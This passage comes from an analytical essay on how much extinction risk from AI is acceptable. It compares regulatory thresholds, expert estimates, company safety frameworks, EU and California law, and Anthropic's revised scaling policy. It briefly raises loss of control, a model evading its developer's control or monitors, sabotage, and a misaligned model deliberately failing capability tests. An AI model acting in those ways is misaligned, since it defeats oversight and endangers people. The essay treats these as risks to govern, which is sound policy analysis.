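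Ranking these fields by strictness makes little sense, because their figures measure different things. The one-in-a-billion figure is for one kind of failure during one hour, whereas the 1-in-10,000 figure covers the total risk that a site poses to one person in a year. The number of hours matters a great deal for AI, because a million copies of a model running all year would accumulate almost 9 billion hours. If each hour carried a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes would be almost nine a year.

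### Thresholds proposed for AI

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, has suggested that the risk of AI causing human extinction should be no higher than one in 100 million a year. The figure is a judgement, because there is no record of human extinctions to derive it from.

With 8.2 billion people alive, the limit still allows an average of 82 deaths a year:

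8,200,000,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 82

Under Russell's limit, nobody would die in nearly every year, but there would be a very small chance each year that everybody would. For any one person, that risk would be a hundredth of the level that HSE calls broadly acceptable. But HSE's limit for a site where an accident could kill 50 people allows only 0.01 expected deaths a year from accidents of that size. Russell's limit therefore looks very strict when judged by the risk to an individual and rather loose when judged by expected deaths.

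Other fields' rules would give very different limits if someone applied them directly to extinction:

| Rule applied to human extinction | Yearly limit | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's upper limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 | 820,000 |
| Aviation's limit, for one copy of a model running all year | About 1 in 114,000 | About 72,000 |
| HSE's broadly acceptable level | 1 in a million | 8,200 |
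| 0.1% of the extinction risk from everything except AI | About 1 in 1.4 million | About 6,000 |
| Russell's limit | 1 in 100 million | 82 |
| 0.1% of the natural extinction risk | 1 in a billion | About 8 |

The limits in the two rows with 0.1% come from applying the nuclear rule to Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk, which are a rough stand-in for extinction risk. He puts the risk from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about 1 in 10,000 per century. His estimates for everything except AI add up to about 7% per century, mostly from other human technologies. The limit is therefore about 700 times higher if AI is compared with all other risks than if it is compared with natural risks alone. Oddly, the higher limit would allow more risk from AI if engineered pandemics became more dangerous.

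Expected deaths also leave out the generations who would never be born, which is why Ord treats extinction as much worse than the deaths of everyone alive. A century of risk at exactly Russell's limit would add up to a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, which would count against Ord's risk budget for humanity's whole lifetime.

An older precedent for such a limit comes from the US atomic bomb project. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, one of its leaders, had been willing to go ahead only if the chance of the explosion destroying the Earth was below about three in a million. Physicists have disputed the story, and the physics made such a disaster practically impossible. But at the time of the first test, a risk of three in a million would have meant about 7,000 expected deaths, and nobody outside the project could have objected to it.

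### How far published estimates are from the limit

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone. He put the chance at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade" (Fortune, 2026).

A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1.05% a year, roughly a million times Russell's limit, and amounts to about 86 million expected deaths a year. Hubinger probably would not spread it evenly, because he said that the risk from current models was low, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. He worries about superintelligence that arises when AI systems help build more capable successors. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with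 our lives* reports that he said Anthropic does not yet have a plan for that problem and is "not clearly on track" to get one.

Other estimates are in the same range. Geoffrey Hinton again gave a figure of about 10%, this time to the BBC, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. In a 2022 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the median estimate was 5% for the chance that advances in AI cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. A different group, asked about the same outcome only where it resulted from people's inability to control AI, gave a median of 10%. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. This suggests that the wording of the question, or chance differences in who answered it, can change the result by a factor of two or more.

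Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of this happening. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) recommends that policymakers supplement experts' guesses with methods that do not require a probability.

However, even a rough guess is useful when the gap is this large. If Hubinger's estimate were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be a thousand times Russell's limit. Someone who thinks the industry already meets the limit would have to believe the estimate is a million times too high, and would then need evidence for a risk far too small to verify by testing.

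The gap does not show that any particular model is over the limit. Hubinger was talking about what the whole industry may build over ten years, while a company's decision is usually about one model that exists now. Anthropic's rating of "low" for its July 2026 models has no number attached, so it does not show whether those models are over the limit.

### What developers specify

Most developers have not said how much risk they would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the safety policies of twelve AI companies in December 2025 against 65 criteria, based largely on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

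Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition for when they applied. The companies also said little about how they would prevent a loss of control over their models, and typically described open research directions rather than safeguards. A reader therefore could not tell from these policies how much misalignment would stop a release, or which measures would bring the risk back down.

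The scores measure companies' written commitments, so a company's practices could be better or worse than its policy suggests. They also reflect a demanding standard in a young field. But Stelling and colleagues found that a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. On analysing and evaluating risk, it would score only 39%, the lowest of the four areas they examined, so companies cannot fix their weaknesses in this area just by copying each other.

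A company that states no risk tolerance still accepts whatever risk remains when it releases a model with a certain set of safeguards, but outsiders cannot see how much that is. Stelling and colleagues add that an explicit figure makes it visible when a company weakens its standards. A company that moved its tolerance from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 would have to explain the change, while one whose policy says only that risk must be "acceptable" could make the same change without editing the policy.

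### What the law specifies

In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The code lists loss of control among four risks that every signatory must assess, along with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the signatory must define measurable tiers, based at least on what a model can do, and explain how it will use them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the signatory must act, for instance by restricting the model or not releasing it.

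The code requires more than Article 9(5) does for high-risk systems, because a company has to commit in advance to a criterion for acceptable risk and show it to the EU's AI Office. But the code sets no maximum probability for any of the four risks, so two companies could set very different criteria for loss of control and both argue that they had followed the code.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of several kinds of behaviour, including a model evading the control of its developer or user. The law therefore covers misalignment as well as misuse, and it applies even to models that a company uses only internally.

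California requires large developers to publish and follow a policy for managing such risks, but does not require them to keep the probability below any given level. Like California, HSE uses a threshold of 50 deaths, but HSE also attaches a frequency to it.

According to Stelling and colleagues, a developer that violates its own policy can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. This gives developers an incentive to keep their policies vague, because the state can enforce a promise to keep the risk of sabotage below 1 in 10,000 more easily than a promise to "consider" appropriate measures. The fine is also tiny for a company such as Anthropic, which raised more than $81 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026.

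### Whether a risk threshold should decide

Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit, have argued that regulators should not simply choose a number and forbid any model whose estimated risk is above it. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, their comments on draft US guidance about misuse, Schuett, Williams and colleagues wrote that the decision to deploy a model should not depend on "comparing risk estimates with risk thresholds". They wanted the guidance to cover other kinds of threshold too, especially capability thresholds, which pair a level of ability with the safeguards required at that level.

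Schuett and two colleagues argued in a 2024 paper on risk thresholds that estimates of AI risk are not reliable enough for a company to base release decisions on them. They recommended that a company use a risk threshold to help choose its capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

Suppose the AI company that uses its model for safety research limits the risk of catastrophic sabotage to 1 in 10,000 a year, and its experts' estimates of that risk range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100. If the company may use the model only when the estimate is within the limit, whoever picks the estimate makes the decision, and managers who want to use the model will prefer the experts with low estimates. A rule that the model must not get past the monitors in more than 1% of test attempts is harder to dispute, because staff can run the test.

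But without a risk threshold, the company cannot explain why it chose 1% rather than 0.1% or 10%. The argument is also weaker for misalignment than for misuse, which the comments were about, because a misaligned model might deliberately fail the test.

Capability thresholds have also proved ambiguous in practice. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in assessing the risk that its models could help people make biological weapons. The models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that it was high. Anthropic then supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

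Staff can use a capability threshold to decide what to do on the day of a release, and outsiders can use a risk threshold to ask whether that capability threshold is set at the right level.

### Anthropic's move away from absolute risk

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to keeping the absolute risk from its models at an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. The company would pause if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped this commitment.

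Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old commitment already had an exception. The first version, from 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. The second version widened the exception to cases where another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers thought the promise to pause was unconditional.

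Anthropic's main reason for the change was that one company cannot control the total risk. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if Anthropic paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace of the technology, and more careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. The July text adds that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

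Anthropic also had practical reasons. It had hoped that reaching a capability threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act, but the thresholds were too ambiguous to make a strong public case, and US politics had turned against regulation. One company might also be unable to put some of the planned safeguards in place alone. According to a report by the research organisation RAND, security strong enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Williams and Freund also mention that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

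The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its standards for misuse and sabotage are now among the recommendations.

The company still has to estimate absolute risk in its Risk Reports, and to say so if it thinks the risk is significant. If it believes the industry's total risk is high but wants to go ahead partly because its own marginal risk is low, it must also compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument from low marginal risk plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide.

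Anthropic has also promised to be stricter when it is clearly ahead. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until there is a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change but became more positive. They think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with an unacceptable risk, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. A pause would also have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously, in a way that a worrying report does not. But they doubted the company would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also think the new reports are valuable, though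 the company still largely assesses its own work.

Others were harsher. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* said the change removed "a core safety commitment". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing. In her view, its policies had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm that chatbots already cause.

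The change in Anthropic's starting point is one of the less obvious changes, but it may be the most important. As Williams and Freund point out, under the old policy Anthropic started with strong safeguards and would weaken them if competitors did not match them. Under the new one, it starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead. If two companies are each willing to match the other's safeguards, both will remain strict if they start strict, but both will remain lax if they start lax and wait for the other to move.

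### How small marginal risks add up

Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that the risk from its own systems is relatively low given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Every developer can make this argument at the same time and be right about its own contribution.

Suppose five companies use similar methods to align their models, and there is a 10% chance that the methods share a hidden flaw. If the flaw exists, each company independently has a 70% chance of causing a catastrophe. If it does not, nobody causes one. A company working alone would therefore create a 7% risk. With all five, the total is

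10% × (1 − 0.3⁵) ≈ 9.98%

If one company stops, the total falls only to

10% × (1 − 0.3⁴) ≈ 9.92%

Each company's marginal risk is thus about 0.06 percentage points, or 1 in 1,800. If a regulator allowed each company a marginal risk of up to 1 in 1,000, all five would pass, although together they would create a risk of almost 10%. Adding up the five marginal risks would not reveal the problem either, because they total less than 0.3%. Most of the risk is not counted in any company's marginal risk, because the other companies would probably cause the catastrophe anyway.

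The philosopher Derek Parfit described a simpler case in 1984. Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference to whether he died, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Parfit's solution was to look at what the two did together.

For AI, this means that a limit has to apply to the industry's total risk. The five companies, or a government acting for them, would have to set that limit and decide what each company must do to keep the total below it. A single company cannot avoid the risks from other developers, but all of the companies together can.

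The example also shows that the argument for staying in the race depends on very small changes in risk. The most careful of the five companies might say that the others would lose its safety research if it left. If this loss raised the chance of the hidden flaw from 10% to 10.06%, the company's departure would leave the world no safer. But if the company's presence makes the others hurry, and this raises the chance of the flaw by a few hundredths of a percentage point, counting only the company's own models would understate the harm it does. These indirect effects can easily be larger than its marginal risk. Nobody can measure them that precisely, and the company that estimates them benefits from continuing.

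Stelling and colleagues found that several companies already measured risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could let standards weaken across the industry. Anthropic's extra conditions are meant to make the argument harder to use. They ensure that more people see it, but everyone who must approve it is inside the company's own governance.

### Whether a company may accept a risk for everyone

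Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers lacked appropriate safeguards. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) points out that this warning was addressed to investors. Securities law requires a company to tell them what could go wrong. They can then decide whether the possible profit is worth the risk, but everyone else faces the same danger without having been asked.

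The day before trading began, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. It also says the company has weakened its safety pledges, and it calls on people to reject a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*).

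The statement does not mention consent or propose a limit on risk, and its signatories could hardly have agreed on a limit. Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that they include AI safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI as quickly as possible. Nate Soares, who wants a worldwide halt, signed the statement, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement. The signatories agree that Anthropic should not be trusted to decide for everyone, which is a claim about who may accept the risk, however large it is.

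Anthropic replies that staying out would not remove the risk. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson says the company wants to create a "race to the top" by showing that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, says in the same article that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. They presumably accept that other companies would continue without Anthropic, but think that it makes the race faster.

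Even if Anthropic is right about the race, that does not show that it may accept the risk on other people's behalf. Suppose five firms want to store explosives under a town, and the most careful one says the town will be safer if it gets the contract. This may be true, and it is a good reason for the town to choose that firm, but it does not give the firm the right to choose for the town.

The firm could answer that the town has no working council, and that one of the five will start digging tomorrow. It then has to decide without permission, and walking away would also affect the town. This is the best case for what Anthropic is doing. But it justifies the firm only while there is no council, so the firm should be trying to create one and should be ready to obey it. Anthropic says that outside bodies should ultimately judge developers' safety arguments, and by June 2026 it had called for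 an "option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. But Constantin reports that the Center for AI Safety has accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills, and Williams and Freund think that its efforts to get stronger regulation fall short of what its own argument requires.

Direct Message News reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opened trading, he promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe and will remain under human control. This sounds like the old commitment to pause. The July policy commits the company to less, because outside the cases it lists, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

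Asking all 8.2 billion people for consent is impossible, and requiring it would give each of them a veto. Nobody applies such a rule elsewhere. Drivers put pedestrians at risk without asking them, and a worldwide halt to AI would also affect people who never agreed to it, such as patients waiting for a treatment AI might have found. But drivers have to obey speed limits and carry insurance, and most pedestrians benefit from the roads. Limits on risk also reflect whether people chose the risk or had it imposed on them. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sets a limit for the public that is ten times as strict as its limit for workers, who are paid for a job they chose.

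If individuals cannot each consent, public institutions can consent on their behalf. The Statement on Superintelligence, published by the Future of Life Institute in 2025, calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is both "strong public buy-in" and a broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. Public buy-in is a separate requirement, so a company could not satisfy it with better evidence. The statement does not say how to measure public support, or whether a majority in one country could accept the risk for the rest of the world.

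A company also has a financial reason to accept too much risk. Suppose, very crudely, that extinction would cost $1 million per person, or $8,200 trillion in all. Anthropic's initial value on the stock market was $1.5 trillion. Under the Gordon–Loeb formula with β at 1, a company that counted only its own $1.5 trillion would accept a probability about 74 times as high as one that counted everybody's loss. Gordon and Loeb did not intend their model for catastrophes, and Anthropic's staff care about more than its share price. But even a well-meaning company has competitors and shareholders. According to City AM, Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, said in a personal capacity that commercial pressure was one reason developers keep going despite believing that AI could cause extinction.

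In the US government, the official who accepts the risk of running an information system does so on behalf of the nation as well as the agency, and is accountable to the public. For Anthropic's models, that decision belongs to two of its executives, or to its board and trust. A US law could transfer the decision to a regulator, but the United States has only about 4% of the world's people. Countries faced a similar problem with aircraft, which fly over people who had no say in the rules of the country that certified them. Under a convention they signed in 1944, governments recognise each other's certificates only if the certificates meet common minimum standards. There is no equivalent for AI developers, so a model that one country approves could put all other countries at risk without their agreement.
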